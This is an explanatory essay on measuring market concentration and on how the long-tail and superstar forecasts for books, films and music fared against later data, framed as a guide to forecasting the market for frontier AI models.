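# What digital media concentration taught about forecasting the market for frontier AI models

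## The measures of concentration used for both markets

Market concentration is the degree to which a few products or firms account for most of a market's sales. In the early 2000s, forecasters disagreed about how the internet would change concentration in books, films and music. Some expected demand to spread over millions of little-known titles (a long-tail effect), while others expected even more of it to gather on the best-sellers (a superstar effect). Since 2022, forecasters have had a similar disagreement about artificial intelligence. Some expect a handful of companies to supply nearly all the powerful AI models, while others expect cheap, downloadable models to spread everywhere. The media forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened, so we can ask whether their record helps us judge the AI forecasts.

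The lessons of digital media concentration for forecasting the market for frontier AI models depend partly on whether people measure the same thing in both markets. Measurement was a weak point of the media debate. In 2010, the research commentary *Long Tails vs. Superstars* noted that researchers still lacked consistent metrics for the long-tail and superstar effects.

### Fixed and marginal cost

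Books and AI models are worth comparing because their costs behave in similar ways. A producer pays a fixed cost once, however many copies it sells, and a marginal cost for each additional copy. The economist Hal Varian's 2001 survey, *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, points out that textbooks often assume a constant fixed cost and a marginal cost of zero, which is rarely true of physical products but usually true of information goods. A song, for example, costs the same to record whether ten people hear it or ten million. Varian saw nearly the same pattern in computer chips, where a factory can cost several billion dollars and one more chip only a few dollars.

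AI models largely fit this pattern. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) studies large models that other firms can adapt to many tasks. It divides their cost into a large fixed cost for training (the process by which a model learns from data), a further cost for each version that a developer tailors to a customer, and a low variable cost for running the model. The variable cost is above zero because every answer uses chip time and electricity.

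Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and one cent on each answer. The average answer costs $1.01 at a billion answers and two cents at 100 billion. A large seller can therefore undercut a small one, which is a main reason for expecting few suppliers. But growth beyond 100 billion answers can lower the average cost by at most one more cent, so the advantage of size shrinks in absolute terms.

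### The curve of sales by rank

Take every book a shop sells, order them from best-selling to worst, and plot sales against rank. The curve drops steeply through the best-sellers and then runs on for a long way close to the floor. That low stretch is the "long tail". A formula known as a power law often describes the curve, or a good part of it:

sales = C × rank^(−a)

The constant C is the sales that the formula assigns to the top title, and the exponent a sets how fast sales fall with rank. The title at rank 100 sells a hundredth as much as the top title if a is 1, and a tenth as much if a is 0.5. A larger exponent means a steeper curve, with more concentration on hits and a thinner tail. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula gives a straight line with slope −a, so a researcher can summarise a market's concentration in one number.

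*A Longer Tail?*, by Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith, did this for books on Amazon, estimating an exponent of 0.871 for 2000 and 0.613 for a comparable sample in 2008. A book at rank 10,000 sells about 13% as many copies as a book at rank 1,000 under the 2000 estimate, and about 24% as many under the 2008 estimate. The line fit much worse in 2008, when it accounted for 31% of the variation in logged sales, compared with 80% in 2000.

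The poor fit greatly affects any estimate of the tail's size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined niche books as those ranked beyond 100,000, which physical shops do not usually stock. When they put a single straight line through their full 2008 sample, they estimated that these books made up 82.57% of Amazon's sales. They then let the slope change along the curve and kept the observations of books that sold nothing in a given week. The straight-line method discards these observations, which were more than half of the sample, because zero has no logarithm. With both changes, the estimated niche share of the same market was 36.7%.

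Statisticians also use another exponent for such data. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* counts how many items there are of each size (for example, how many books sold about 10,000 copies) and calls the exponent of that distribution α. For an exact power law, a = 1/(α − 1), so an α of 2.5 corresponds to an a of about 0.67. A larger α means fewer very large items and therefore less concentration, the opposite of a larger a. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019) also distinguishes the rank form from the size form. The Amazon figures are rank exponents. Newman also warned against estimating either exponent by fitting a straight line to logged data. When he generated a million artificial numbers with an α of 2.5, a line fitted to their histogram gave 2.26.

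### Absolute share and relative share

Researchers can measure concentration without fitting a curve by adding up the sales of the top items. Absolute share is the share of sales going to a fixed number of top items, such as the top 10,000. Relative share is the share going to a fixed percentage of items, such as the top 1%. The choice between them hardly affects the trend while a catalogue stays the same size, but it can matter when the size changes, as it did for online catalogues.

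A hypothetical shop has 100 titles, and the top 10 take 60% of sales. The shop moves online and its catalogue grows to 1,000 titles. The top 10 then take 40% of sales, and the top 100 take 75%.

| | 100 titles | 1,000 titles |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute share (top 10 titles) | 60% | 40% |
| Relative share (top 10% of titles) | 60% | 75% |

The ten biggest hits lost a third of their share of sales, which supports the long-tail view. But the top tenth of the catalogue now takes 75% of sales, up from 60%, and the other 900 titles divide the rest, so the same data also support the superstar view. Neither measure tracks the hits' absolute sales. If the shop's total sales doubled over the same period, the top 10 sold a third more copies than before.

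Absolute share can fall because the catalogue has grown, even if the shape of demand hasn't changed. When the exponent a is below 1 and the catalogue is long, the top K of N titles account for roughly (K/N)^(1−a) of sales. If a is 0.5, this is the square root of K/N, so the top 10,000 of a million books account for 10% of sales. If the catalogue grows to four million books and a stays the same, the top 10,000 account for only 5%, while the top 1% still account for 10%.

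Tan and Netessine, in *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?*, met the problem in real data: 100 million ratings that Netflix customers gave to films and television series between 2000 and 2005. The number of titles with ratings grew from 4,470 to 17,768. In absolute terms the hits lost share. In relative terms they gained it, and the top 20% of titles went from 86% of ratings to 90%. (Ratings are a stand-in for demand here, and customers did not rate everything they rented.)

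Tan and Netessine preferred the relative measure. People offered five films may settle on one, while people offered 500 may spread over 100, and in both cases they are choosing the top 20%. Tan and Netessine therefore thought it odd to reserve the word "hit" for a single film in both cases. The relative measure seems right for studying how buyers spread across the available titles, but it is less useful for finding how many titles cover half of the market, because that is a count.

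Relative share also depends on which products are counted. Tan and Netessine left out titles that nobody rated in the month, which, as they acknowledged, made it easier to find a long-tail effect. Netflix reported 55,000 titles in 2005, and 37,232 of them had no ratings in the data. If those were included, the top 20% would be 11,000 titles with well over 90% of the ratings. The problem is worse for AI models, because public repositories hold a great many that hardly anyone uses.

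### HHI and CR4

Two summary measures of market concentration are common. CR4 is the combined market share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, with shares expressed as percentages. A market of four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% has a CR4 of 100% and an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The HHI ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, which is about 3.3 in this example.

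The HHI gives the largest firms extra weight by squaring market shares, while CR4 does not. ULearnGo's *The Herfindahl-Hirshman Index*, a textbook chapter, compares an industry of five firms with 20% each to one in which a single firm has 77% and the rest have 1% each. CR4 is 80% in both, but the HHI is 2,000 in the first and 5,952 in the second.

American antitrust agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if the 40% firm in the example bought the 10% firm, the HHI would rise by 800.

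These thresholds are policy choices and can change. The 2010 guidelines set the presumption at 2,500 points and an increase of 200 (Macheel 2024), so a market at 2,000 points crossed the threshold in 2023 without any firm's share changing. In February 2025, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson told his staff that the agency would keep the 2023 guidelines for the foreseeable future.

The larger weakness, which Macheel also stressed, is that the analyst has to define the market. Apple's iPhone could belong to a market of all mobile phones, all smartphones or only expensive smartphones. Suppose the four firms above make up only half of a wider market, and fifty firms with 1% each make up the other half. The four firms' shares become 20, 15, 10 and 5%, the HHI falls from 3,000 to 800, and CR4 falls from 100% to 50%, even though no firm's sales have changed. An HHI for "AI models"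 has the same weakness, because the analyst has to decide whether a free model that runs on a laptop competes with the most capable model on sale.

Measures of concentration also depend on what the shares count. Analysts usually use shares of revenue, but for AI they often have shares of usage instead, counted in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A model's token share is its share of the text processed, and its spend share is its share of the money paid. The two can differ widely. If a cheap model processes 80 million tokens at $0.50 per million and an expensive one processes 20 million at $5 per million, the cheap model has 80% of the tokens but 29% of the spending ($40 of $140).

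### The three layers

Concentration at one layer, or level, of a market is a poor guide to concentration at another. Media and AI each have three relevant layers.

| Layer | Media | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A book, film or song | A model |
| Producer | A publisher, studio or record label | The company that develops the model |
| Distributor | A bookshop, rental firm or streaming service | The service that hosts the model |

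The Amazon figures show why the distinction is needed. Niche books made up more than a third of Amazon's book sales in 2008, so sales were fairly spread out across titles, but all of them went through a single distributor. The long-tail and superstar arguments were mostly about titles, while forecasts about AI are mostly about developers. Comparing an HHI for AI developers with a top-1% share for books would therefore mean very little, because the two figures measure different layers in different ways.

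Companies can also occupy more than one layer. A developer that runs its own model and sells access to it is both producer and distributor. Vipra and Korinek worried that a firm strong in models could extend its power into the products that other firms build on them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date, so the group changes over time. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek put OpenAI's GPT-4 at the front. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are published. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, is an early example. A closed model is available only through its developer or hosts the developer approves. The capability lag is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one.

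Once a developer releases a model with open weights, any company can host it, and customers can run it privately on their own machines. Legal book and film sales have no close parallel, since a publisher chooses which shops sell its books. Private use may involve no payment to a developer and appear in no host's records, so both token share and spend share can understate it.

All of this affects oversight leverage, which is how much of an activity an overseer can reach by acting on a few organisations. In the four-firm market above, rules that bind the two largest firms cover 70% of sales. An overseer who can direct the developer of a closed model can have it changed or withdrawn for every user. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies already in circulation, so the overseer's reach depends mainly on how many hosts there are and how many users run the model themselves.

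## What was predicted for digital media, 1981 to 2006

Few forecasters of digital media said which layer they meant or how they would measure concentration. They did explain why they expected sales to become concentrated or spread out, and those explanations largely determine what to measure. The superstar explanations came first, the earliest about ten years before the web.

### Superstars and winner-take-all markets

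In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen set out to explain why a few performers earn so much and dominate their fields. Part of his answer was that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so hearing three mediocre singers does not make up for missing a great one.

Rosen derived this from the time a listener spends. To attend a concert, a listener gives up the ticket price and an evening, and the evening is worth the same whoever is singing. If z is the quality of the concert, v is what listeners will give up per unit of quality, and s is the value of the evening, the ticket price is p = vz − s. If v is $1 and s is $60, a singer of quality 100 can charge $40 and a singer of quality 110 can charge $50, so 10% higher quality brings a 25% higher price.

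Rosen also argued that singing to a larger audience, like selling another copy of a recording, takes almost no extra effort. The better singer can therefore charge more and sell more, so a slight advantage in talent can lead to a much larger income. In his model, crowding limits the star's audience, because a seat at the back of a stadium is worth less than one in a small hall. Records and broadcasting loosen that limit. Rosen thought they had already widened the reach of top performers, and he asked what cable television, video cassettes and home computers would do next.

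His argument depends on buyers at least roughly agreeing about who is best. If their tastes differ enough, cheap reproduction could instead let many specialists each reach a scattered audience. Much of the later disagreement is about how much buyers' tastes differ.

The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook widened the argument in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). They described markets in which pay depends more on rank than on absolute performance, so a close second may earn a fraction of the winner's income. They expected better communications to create more such markets, well beyond entertainment. Cheap copying was only one of the causes they listed. Another was limited "mental shelf space": people can remember only so many firms and individuals, and the competition to be among them keeps intensifying. A website with room for every book ever printed does not remove this limit, because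 the limit comes from readers' memory rather than the size of shops.

Frank and Cook gave so many causes, without ranking them, that it is hard to name an observation that would refute the whole theory. But they predicted fairly clearly that the top few sellers would take a growing share of income in a growing number of markets. Rosen's 1996 review of their book was largely dismissive.

### Shirky's weblogs

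Weblogs were a good place to see whether stars would emerge without gatekeepers, since they cost almost nothing to start and no editor chose between them. Clay Shirky's *Power Laws, Weblogs, and Inequality* (2003) ranked 433 of them by how many links they received from other sites. The top dozen had 20% of the links and the top 50 had half. Two-thirds of the blogs had fewer links than the average.

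Shirky, who wrote about the internet's social side, explained the pattern with a thought experiment in which a thousand people each pick their ten favourite blogs. If every blog has the same chance with every reader, popularity is spread roughly evenly. If each pick instead makes that blog slightly more likely to attract the next reader, early leads compound and a few blogs end up far ahead, although nobody intended it. This happens whether readers follow one another because the popular blogs are better, because of marketing, or because they like reading what their friends read. Unlike Rosen's explanation, Shirky's does not require stars to be more talented than everyone else.

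Shirky predicted that the gap between the most popular blogs and the rest would grow as the number of blogs grew, and that it would get harder each year for a newcomer to become widely read. He described the gap with the 1/N rule, a power law with an exponent of 1, but his own data were much flatter. Under that rule, the top 12 of his 433 blogs would have had about 47% of the links, more than twice their actual share. He noted that other formulas give gentler or steeper slopes.

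Shirky compared the first-ranked blog with the median one, and that choice of measure matters more than the slope. Under the 1/N rule, growth from 433 blogs to 4,330 raises the ratio between the two from about 217 to about 2,165, while the leader's share of all links falls from about 15% to 11%. Shirky's gap can therefore widen while the top blog loses share, so his prediction is compatible with much of what the long-tail forecasters expected. He wrote of a "long tail of weblogs" 20 months before the phrase became famous, and expected the blogs in it to become conversations among friends, with little traffic.

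### Sales estimated from Amazon's rankings

The long-tail side began with an attempt to measure something Amazon kept private. The company published every book's sales rank but not its sales. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2003), in *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy*, worked out one from the other. They obtained actual weekly Amazon sales for a sample of books, about 900 observations in all, and matched each figure with the book's rank that week. The power law they fitted to these pairs, written in logarithms, is:

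ln(sales) = 10.526 − 0.871 × ln(rank)

On this line a book at rank 1,000 sells about 91 copies a week, and a book at rank 100,000 sells fewer than two. The economists could now estimate the sales of any book from its rank alone, and the sales of a whole group of books by adding up the area under the curve. Between two ranks x and y, that area is proportional to y^0.129 − x^0.129, where 0.129 is 1 minus the exponent. With 2.3 million books in print and a large shop stocking about 100,000, the share of sales outside the shop's range is:

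(2,300,000^0.129 − 100,000^0.129) / (2,300,000^0.129 − 1) = (6.62 − 4.42) / (6.62 − 1) ≈ 39%

Later writers often quoted this 39%, but part of it covers books the economists never observed. The lowest-selling book in the sample ranked 961,367th, and they extended the straight line from there to rank 2.3 million. By the same arithmetic, books in that extended range account for about an eighth of all sales and almost a third of the tail. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later acknowledged that the straight line may have overstated the tail.

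They also estimated how much buyers gained from the tail. About $24.6 billion of books sold in 2000, 6% of them online, and buyers spent roughly $579 million on niche titles over the internet. Some of those buyers would have paid more, and the size of that extra benefit depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, the benefit equals spending divided by one less than the elasticity. Elasticities of 1.79 and 1.56 give approximately the published range of $731 million to $1.03 billion. In the working-paper version, *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy*, the economists estimated that this benefit was five or more times what book buyers had gained from competition and lower prices online.

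Best-sellers need not lose sales for this to happen, since a reader who finds an obscure gardening manual on Amazon may buy the best-seller too. The effect on the whole book trade was also small at that date, since 39% of the 6% of books that sold online is about 2.4% of all sales. *What's with the Long Tail?* (2005), an early critical blog post, doubted that the internet was the cause. It argued that a bigger shop always sells relatively more unpopular titles, and that Amazon compares with a Barnes & Noble superstore much as the superstore compares with a corner bookshop.

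The 2003 figure is for a single year, but in 2006 the same three economists gave reasons to expect the tail to grow. Readers who came across niche books might develop a taste for them, and publishers would then have reason to produce more. Search tools, reviews and recommendations could also help obscure titles more than famous ones.

### Anderson's article of 2004

In Wired's *The Long Tail* (2004), its editor-in-chief, Chris Anderson, had by then made the much larger claim that hits are partly a result of scarce space. A cinema needs about 1,500 people over two weeks to justify showing a film, and a record shop needs to sell two copies of a CD a year to pay for the half inch of shelf it occupies. Both must find those customers nearby. An Indian film could open on only two American screens, although 1.7 million Indians lived in the United States, because most cinemas had too few of them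 living nearby.

An online service can add a title for almost nothing and sell it anywhere, so a miss earns the same margin per sale as a hit. Anderson inferred that people's tastes had always been more varied than the charts suggested, and that demand would move towards niches once they were available. He and Rosen both started from the fact that copies are cheap to make, but they reached opposite forecasts, largely because Rosen assumed that buyers agree about quality and Anderson assumed that they want different things.

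Anderson thought that availability had to come with lower prices and help finding things. When the music service Rhapsody briefly cut songs from 99 cents to 49, it sold three times as many. MP3.com, which let any band upload its music, had failed because it offered only unknown acts and gave visitors no familiar place to start. His best-known example was *Touching the Void*, a nearly forgotten mountaineering book. Amazon's software recommended it to readers of a newer best-seller, *Into Thin Air*, which it eventually outsold by more than two to one. The recommendations rescued an obscure book, but they turned it into a hit through the kind of feedback that Shirky had described.

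The article's evidence came from four companies. Ecast ran digital jukeboxes with more than 150,000 tracks, and its chief executive told Anderson that 99% of the top 10,000 titles sold or rented at least once a month. People usually guessed 20%. But the 99% figure doesn't measure how much each title sold. If ten songs sold a million copies each and the other 9,990 sold one copy each, the figure would be 100%, even though the ten hits made up 99.9% of sales.

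The other three claims do concern shares of sales:

| Service | Titles in catalogue | Where Anderson drew the line | Share beyond the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.3 million | 130,000, a Barnes & Noble store's stock | More than half |
| Netflix | 25,000 | 3,000, a Blockbuster store's stock | A fifth |
| Rhapsody | 735,000 | 10,000 | More than half |

For Amazon and Netflix, the dividing line is roughly what a physical shop carries. For Rhapsody it is well below that, since Anderson put a typical record shop's stock at about 40,000 tracks. A chart published with the article drew the line at Wal-Mart's 39,000 songs, which put 22% of Rhapsody's plays in the tail. So only the Amazon claim showed more sales from outside a shop's range than from inside it.

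Anderson also wrote that most successful internet businesses aggregate the long tail in some way. He said that Google earned most of its money from small advertisers and that eBay dealt mainly in niche and one-off goods. Aggregation favours large distributors, since a buyer with unusual tastes does best at the shop that stocks everything. Anderson did not forecast how many aggregators would survive.

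### The corrections and the book

The Amazon figure lasted about a year. Anderson was still using it at a conference in 2005, where he also said he expected hits to remain substantial (Knowledge at Wharton, 2005). The figure was his own update of the 2003 estimate, and he had not published the calculation. On the original curve, books beyond rank 130,000 make up about 36% of sales, so his update had to raise that share a great deal. *What's with the Long Tail?* quotes an email in which he called his numbers too high and said that 20% to 30% would not surprise him.

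By August 2005 newer data put the tail at between a quarter and a third of Amazon's sales, according to the blog post *long tail for quants* (2005). The same month *The Long Tail of Amazon Gets Shorter* (2005) noted that Amazon had changed its ranking system in late 2004, from a mixture of recent and total sales to recent sales almost alone, which makes earlier and later estimates hard to compare. It also noted that the 130,000 books in a superstore change during the year, so the tail's share of sales depends on the period measured as well as on where the tail begins.

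Anderson's book, also called *The Long Tail*, appeared in July 2006 and gave a figure of 25% for Amazon. The source of that figure is not entirely clear, but one blog, *The Long Tail Pareto Ad Nauseum*, traces it to a rough estimate by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Replying to a critic that month, Anderson (2006), in *The Backlash, Chapter 1*, defined the tail as products that the dominant physical retailer in a sector does not stock. On that definition, the tail made up 21% to 40% of sales at Rhapsody, Netflix and Amazon, and he agreed that it did not exceed the head at any of them. He expected Rhapsody's tail to equal its head within five years, which is the only forecast in the debate with both a number and a date.

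In 2004 Anderson had stated as fact that niches outsold hits at Amazon, but in the book he asked what would happen if they did. The critic Tom Slee emphasised this change in *The Long Fail* (2008), a guest article for The Register. In his defence, Anderson said the jacket had always used the future conditional.

Anderson's summary of his book, The Marketing Society's *The Long Tail*, sets out the revised theory in steps. Cheap tools multiply niche products, cheap distribution makes them available, and filters such as recommendations and rankings lead buyers to them. The demand curve then flattens, hits become relatively less popular, and niches together can rival them. These conditions make the theory more plausible but also harder to refute, because its defenders can blame poor filters if the curve doesn't flatten. Slee's related complaint in *More Long Tail* was that Anderson defined the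 long tail differently from one passage to the next. Tim Wu, reviewing the book for Slate, accepted the idea for cultural products but thought Anderson overreached by extending it to everything.

Anderson, however, insisted on measuring the share held by a fixed number of top titles. Lee Gomes of the Wall Street Journal had argued against him in *It May Be a Long Time Before the Long Tail Is Wagging the Web* (2006) that 2.7% of Amazon's titles brought in 75% of its revenue. This matches the 25% tail if the 2.7% is about 100,000 books out of 3.7 million. Gomes also found that the top 10% of songs drew about 90% of plays at Ecast and 86% at Rhapsody. Anderson rejected percentages of a catalogue as meaningless when the catalogue can grow without limit. In *The beginner's guide to critiquing the Long Tail* (2007), he instead noted that Netflix's top 100 films had fallen from 27% of rentals to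 17% as its catalogue grew from 4,000 titles to more than 70,000. By his own measure, a rising share for a fixed number of hits would therefore count against him.

### The predictions as testable statements

The superstar and long-tail forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Hits and obscure titles can both gain share if the titles in between lose it. A record label can also grow more dominant while its sales spread over more songs, which would fit Rosen's forecast for producers and Anderson's for titles. Most of the forecasters gave no date or threshold, so most rows of the table can be checked only for the direction of change.

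| Forecast | Layer | Measure | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen (1981): cheap reproduction lets the best serve everyone | Producer | Share of revenue going to a fixed number of top performers | Up |
| Frank and Cook (1995): winner-take-all markets spread | Producer and title | Share of revenue going to the top few, compared across many markets | Up, in more markets |
| Shirky (2003): popularity feeds on itself | Title | Audience of the first-ranked item divided by that of the median item | Up as the number of items grows |
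| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2003, with the reasons they gave in 2006): online variety feeds niche demand | Title | Share of Amazon's book sales beyond rank 100,000, estimated at 39% for 2000 | Up |
| Wired (2004): niches outsell hits | Title | Share of online sales from titles that a large physical shop does not stock | Up, to more than half |
| The Marketing Society (2006): the demand curve flattens | Title | Absolute share of the top titles, and the rank exponent a | Both down |
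| Anderson (2006): Rhapsody's tail equals its head | Title | Share of Rhapsody's plays from songs that the dominant physical retailer does not stock | Up, to half by 2011 |
| Wired (2004): successful internet firms aggregate the tail | Distributor | CR4 or HHI of online shops and services | Not stated |

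## What sales of books, films and music showed, 2006 to 2012

The main tests of these forecasts appeared between 2007 and 2009 and used records of home videos, songs and books. Nearly all of them measured concentration among titles, so they can show whether niches gained on hits, as Anderson expected, but little about producers or distributors.

### Home videos in American shops

*Superstars and Underdogs* (Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee, 2007) analysed weekly American sales of DVDs and VHS tapes from January 2000 to August 2005. Its random sample of nearly 5,500 titles came from Nielsen VideoScan, which collects sales figures from shops and websites. For each week, Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee counted the titles that sold no copies, one to ten copies, and so on up to more than 125, a level about one title in ten reached. They then used a regression to estimate how each count had changed since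 2000, holding constant the mix of genres, age ratings and formats. A second version also held constant the number of titles on offer.

| Copies of a title sold in a week | Number of such titles in 2005, as a multiple of 2000 | Same, holding the number of titles on offer constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.61 | 2.02 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.82 | 1.55 |
| 11 to 28 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| 29 to 125 | 1.79 | 0.85 |
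| More than 125 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The paper's abstract and introduction give different multiples because the abstract uses the middle column and the introduction uses the right-hand one. In both columns, slow-selling titles multiplied, which is a long-tail effect, but titles that sold no copies multiplied faster. In a typical week of 2000, 74% of the titles on offer sold at least one copy, compared with 46% in 2005.

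Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee thought that the growing supply of titles explained little of the increase in unsold and slow-selling titles, because each additional title multiplied their counts by a factor very close to 1. But the sample grew by about 4,300 titles over the period, and a tiny effect per title can compound into a large one. Holding supply constant cut the multiple for unsold titles by more than half, and the 2005 figures for unsold and slow-selling titles were no longer statistically significant. Much of the increase may reflect studios releasing more videos.

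The drop in the number of titles selling more than 125 copies survived that control, and Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee read it as a superstar effect, with success concentrating in fewer titles. But in the raw counts, the number of titles selling more than 87 copies in a typical week rose from 257 in 2000 to 401 in 2004. The drop appears only after the regression adjusts for the changing mix of titles, above all the switch from tape to disc. DVDs went from about 24% of units sold to nearly 97% in those years.

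The same switch complicates another of their results, that sales of hits fell, and fell more than sales of other titles. Sales of VHS best-sellers collapsed as buyers abandoned tape, but DVD best-sellers declined less than other DVDs. With title characteristics held constant, a DVD at the 99th percentile of sales sold about 40% less in 2005 than in 2000, while one in the middle sold about 68% less.

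The changes in sales shares were also mixed. The top 10% of DVD titles rose from 84% to 91% of DVD sales, but the top 1% fell from 54% to 51%. The gain therefore went to successful titles below the top 1%.

This was also an indirect test of the internet's effect on demand. Online sales of videos came to about $1.5 billion in 2005, less than a tenth of all video sales, and Nielsen did not report them separately. Wal-Mart gave Nielsen no figures. Since its shops carried only about 1,500 DVD titles, the missing sales were probably mostly hits.

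### Songs on Rhapsody and films at Quickflix

Subscription services offered a better test because their customers could choose from the whole catalogue without paying extra for each title. In *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?*, published in Harvard Business Review, Elberse (2008) used three months of 2006 records from Rhapsody, the music service Anderson had relied on. More than 60,000 subscribers had played songs 32 million times, from a catalogue of just over a million tracks. The top 10% of tracks had 78% of plays, and the top 1% had 32%.

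She found less concentration at Quickflix, an Australian service that rented DVDs by post. Over six months of 2006, the top 10% of its nearly 16,000 titles had 48% of rentals and the top 1% had 18%. Comparing these shares with Rhapsody's is risky because the catalogues differ so much in size. The top 1% was about 10,000 songs at Rhapsody and about 160 films at Quickflix.

Anderson accepted Elberse's figures but disputed what they meant. Marginal Revolution's *Has “The Long Tail” been refuted?* quotes part of his reply, in which he cited her remark that 1% of a million tracks is still 10,000, about as much music as a typical Wal-Mart stocked. If those 10,000 tracks are the head, the head has 32% of plays and the tail 68%, which he took as confirmation of his theory. According to Boston's *Dialogue Regarding The Long Tail*, Elberse answered that Anderson was inconsistent about where the head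 ended.

Elberse had a point. The chart published with Anderson's 2004 article put Wal-Mart's stock at 39,000 songs, equal to about the top 3.7% of Rhapsody's catalogue. If the tail starts there, its share must be between 22% and 68%, and interpolating between her two figures gives roughly 42% to 47%. That is a large share, and probably larger than in 2004, but still smaller than the head's.

To study changes over time, Elberse used Nielsen's figures for recorded music from January 2005 to April 2007, covering a random sample of 3,300 artists. Digital sales rose from a third of units to nearly two-thirds. Sales shifted towards the tail, more so for digital music than for discs, yet sales of digital tracks were more concentrated than sales of physical albums. Part of that difference may arise because people who buy tracks can get the single without also paying for an album's obscure songs.

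This study also found that artists on small independent labels gained some share among the least popular titles but lost share among the more popular ones to stars on the major labels. A record company with several stars could therefore gain from the digital market even as the number of different songs sold grew.

Elberse reported that 3.9 million different digital tracks sold at least once in 2007, and that 91% of them sold fewer than 100 copies. Like the jukebox statistic that had impressed Anderson, this figure counts titles and leaves out their combined sales. Since 24% of the tracks sold exactly one copy, the 91% could together have sold anywhere from about 6 million to about 260 million copies. The figure does show that the typical track earned its maker almost nothing, which mattered most to Elberse because she was advising companies on where to invest.

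She also found that Quickflix customers who rented at least one title from the least popular tenth averaged 50 rentals in six months, against 20 for customers who rented at least one from the most popular tenth. Even the first group took 34% of their rentals from the most popular tenth and only 8% from the least popular. Chance would produce some of the gap in total rentals, because people who rent more films have more opportunities to pick an obscure one. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a large audience that prefers niches to hits, and customers also gave obscure titles lower ratings.

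The economics blog Marginal Revolution did not accept that Elberse had won the argument. It suggested that best-sellers and the far tail might both be gaining while titles in the middle lost, and that dividing a catalogue into tenths misses new genres. Blogs, for example, had barely existed 15 years earlier, and their readers were concentrated on a few sites from the start.

### Netflix by rank

Measures of concentration diverged even more sharply in the ratings that Tan and Netessine studied, where the top 20% of titles rose from 86% to 90% of demand between 2000 and 2005. The top 1% rose from 14.2% to 25.5%, while the top 500 titles fell from 70.8% to 48.3%. The top 1% grew from about 45 films to 178 over the period, so its two shares describe groups of different sizes. The 50 most-rated films fell from 15.7% to 10% of demand. *Choice and the Long Tail at Netflix* (2007), a blog post, had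 already pointed out that a fixed number of films can also be a changing proportion of the catalogue, since the top 100 films were 2.24% of rated titles in 2000 but only 0.56% in 2005.

Tan and Netessine also reported that niches lost demand on either measure. The 1,000 least-rated titles, for instance, fell from 0.24% of ratings to 0.03%. But counting up from the bottom causes trouble when the catalogue grows. In 2000 the bottom 1,000 were the titles ranked from about 3,500 to 4,500, and in 2005 they were the titles ranked from about 16,800 to 17,800. Counting down from the top, their own figures give a different result:

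| Rank by number of ratings | Share of ratings, 2000 | Share of ratings, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | 70.8% | 48.3% |
| 501 to about 3,500 | 28.9% | 41.8% |
| Beyond about 3,500 | 0.2% | 9.9% |

The top 500 films lost more than 22 percentage points of share. Films ranked 501 to 3,500 gained about 13 of those points, and films beyond rank 3,500 gained about 10. A video shop typically stocked between 3,000 and 5,000 titles, so more than half of the shift went to films that an ordinary shop could have carried.

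Anderson's reanalysis reached much the same conclusion. Knowledge at Wharton reported in September 2009 that he had found less demand for the top 500 titles, more for the middle of the curve, and about 15% of demand beyond the top 3,000. In 2004 he had put the equivalent share of Netflix's rentals at a fifth. The 15% figure assumes that a shop stocks exactly the 3,000 films that Netflix customers rate most often. A real shop would stock some others, so more of Netflix's demand would fall outside its range.

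Anderson defended absolute share with the example of a catalogue that grows from 1,000 items to 100,000. Half of sales come from the top 100 items at first and from the top 1,000 afterwards, so buyers are choosing more widely. Relative share makes hits seem to matter far more, because the items that account for half of sales fall from 10% of the catalogue to 1%. Anderson called this apparent increase a statistical illusion.

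Netessine answered that the right measure depends on what a title costs to keep. Netflix had to buy, store and post physical discs, so a catalogue with thousands of titles that found no audience was expensive. Relative share measures whether demand is keeping up with the catalogue. He put Rhapsody's cost of stocking another song at zero and agreed that the long-tail model could work there.

Slee rejected both readings because Anderson had defined the tail by what physical retailers stock, and ratings from a single online service could not test that definition. Rough Type's *Netflix's tail massage* questioned the data themselves. The writer, a long-standing subscriber, had noticed that Netflix designed its search and recommendation tools to lead customers away from newly released hits. If so, some of the hits' lost share reflects how Netflix managed its stock, and a shop without that policy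 might have seen a smaller shift.

Growth in the audience may also have affected relative share. The number of customers in the data rose from 8,227 to 451,435, and a film entered the count as soon as anyone rated it. More customers would bring more obscure films into the count even if tastes hadn't changed, and as the count grows, the top 1% includes more films.

Tan and Netessine took up part of this problem in later versions. The 2011 version used two sets of film-rental data and allowed for the possibility that demand affects how many titles a company offers. The final version, published with Lorin Hitt in 2017, again found that more variety was likely to increase concentration, and that this was not just because the added films included many that few people wanted. Additional titles took demand away from every film, but less from hits than from niche films.

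### Refitting Amazon's curve

The books dispute was different because both estimates came from the same economists, using the same data and the same definition of a niche. In the summer of 2008, Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied ten weeks of Amazon sales and ranks for 1,598 titles, all from one large publisher. Their earlier sample had stopped at rank 961,367. The new one ran past rank five million and included 569 observations beyond rank one million, so they could check the part of the curve they had previously had to guess.

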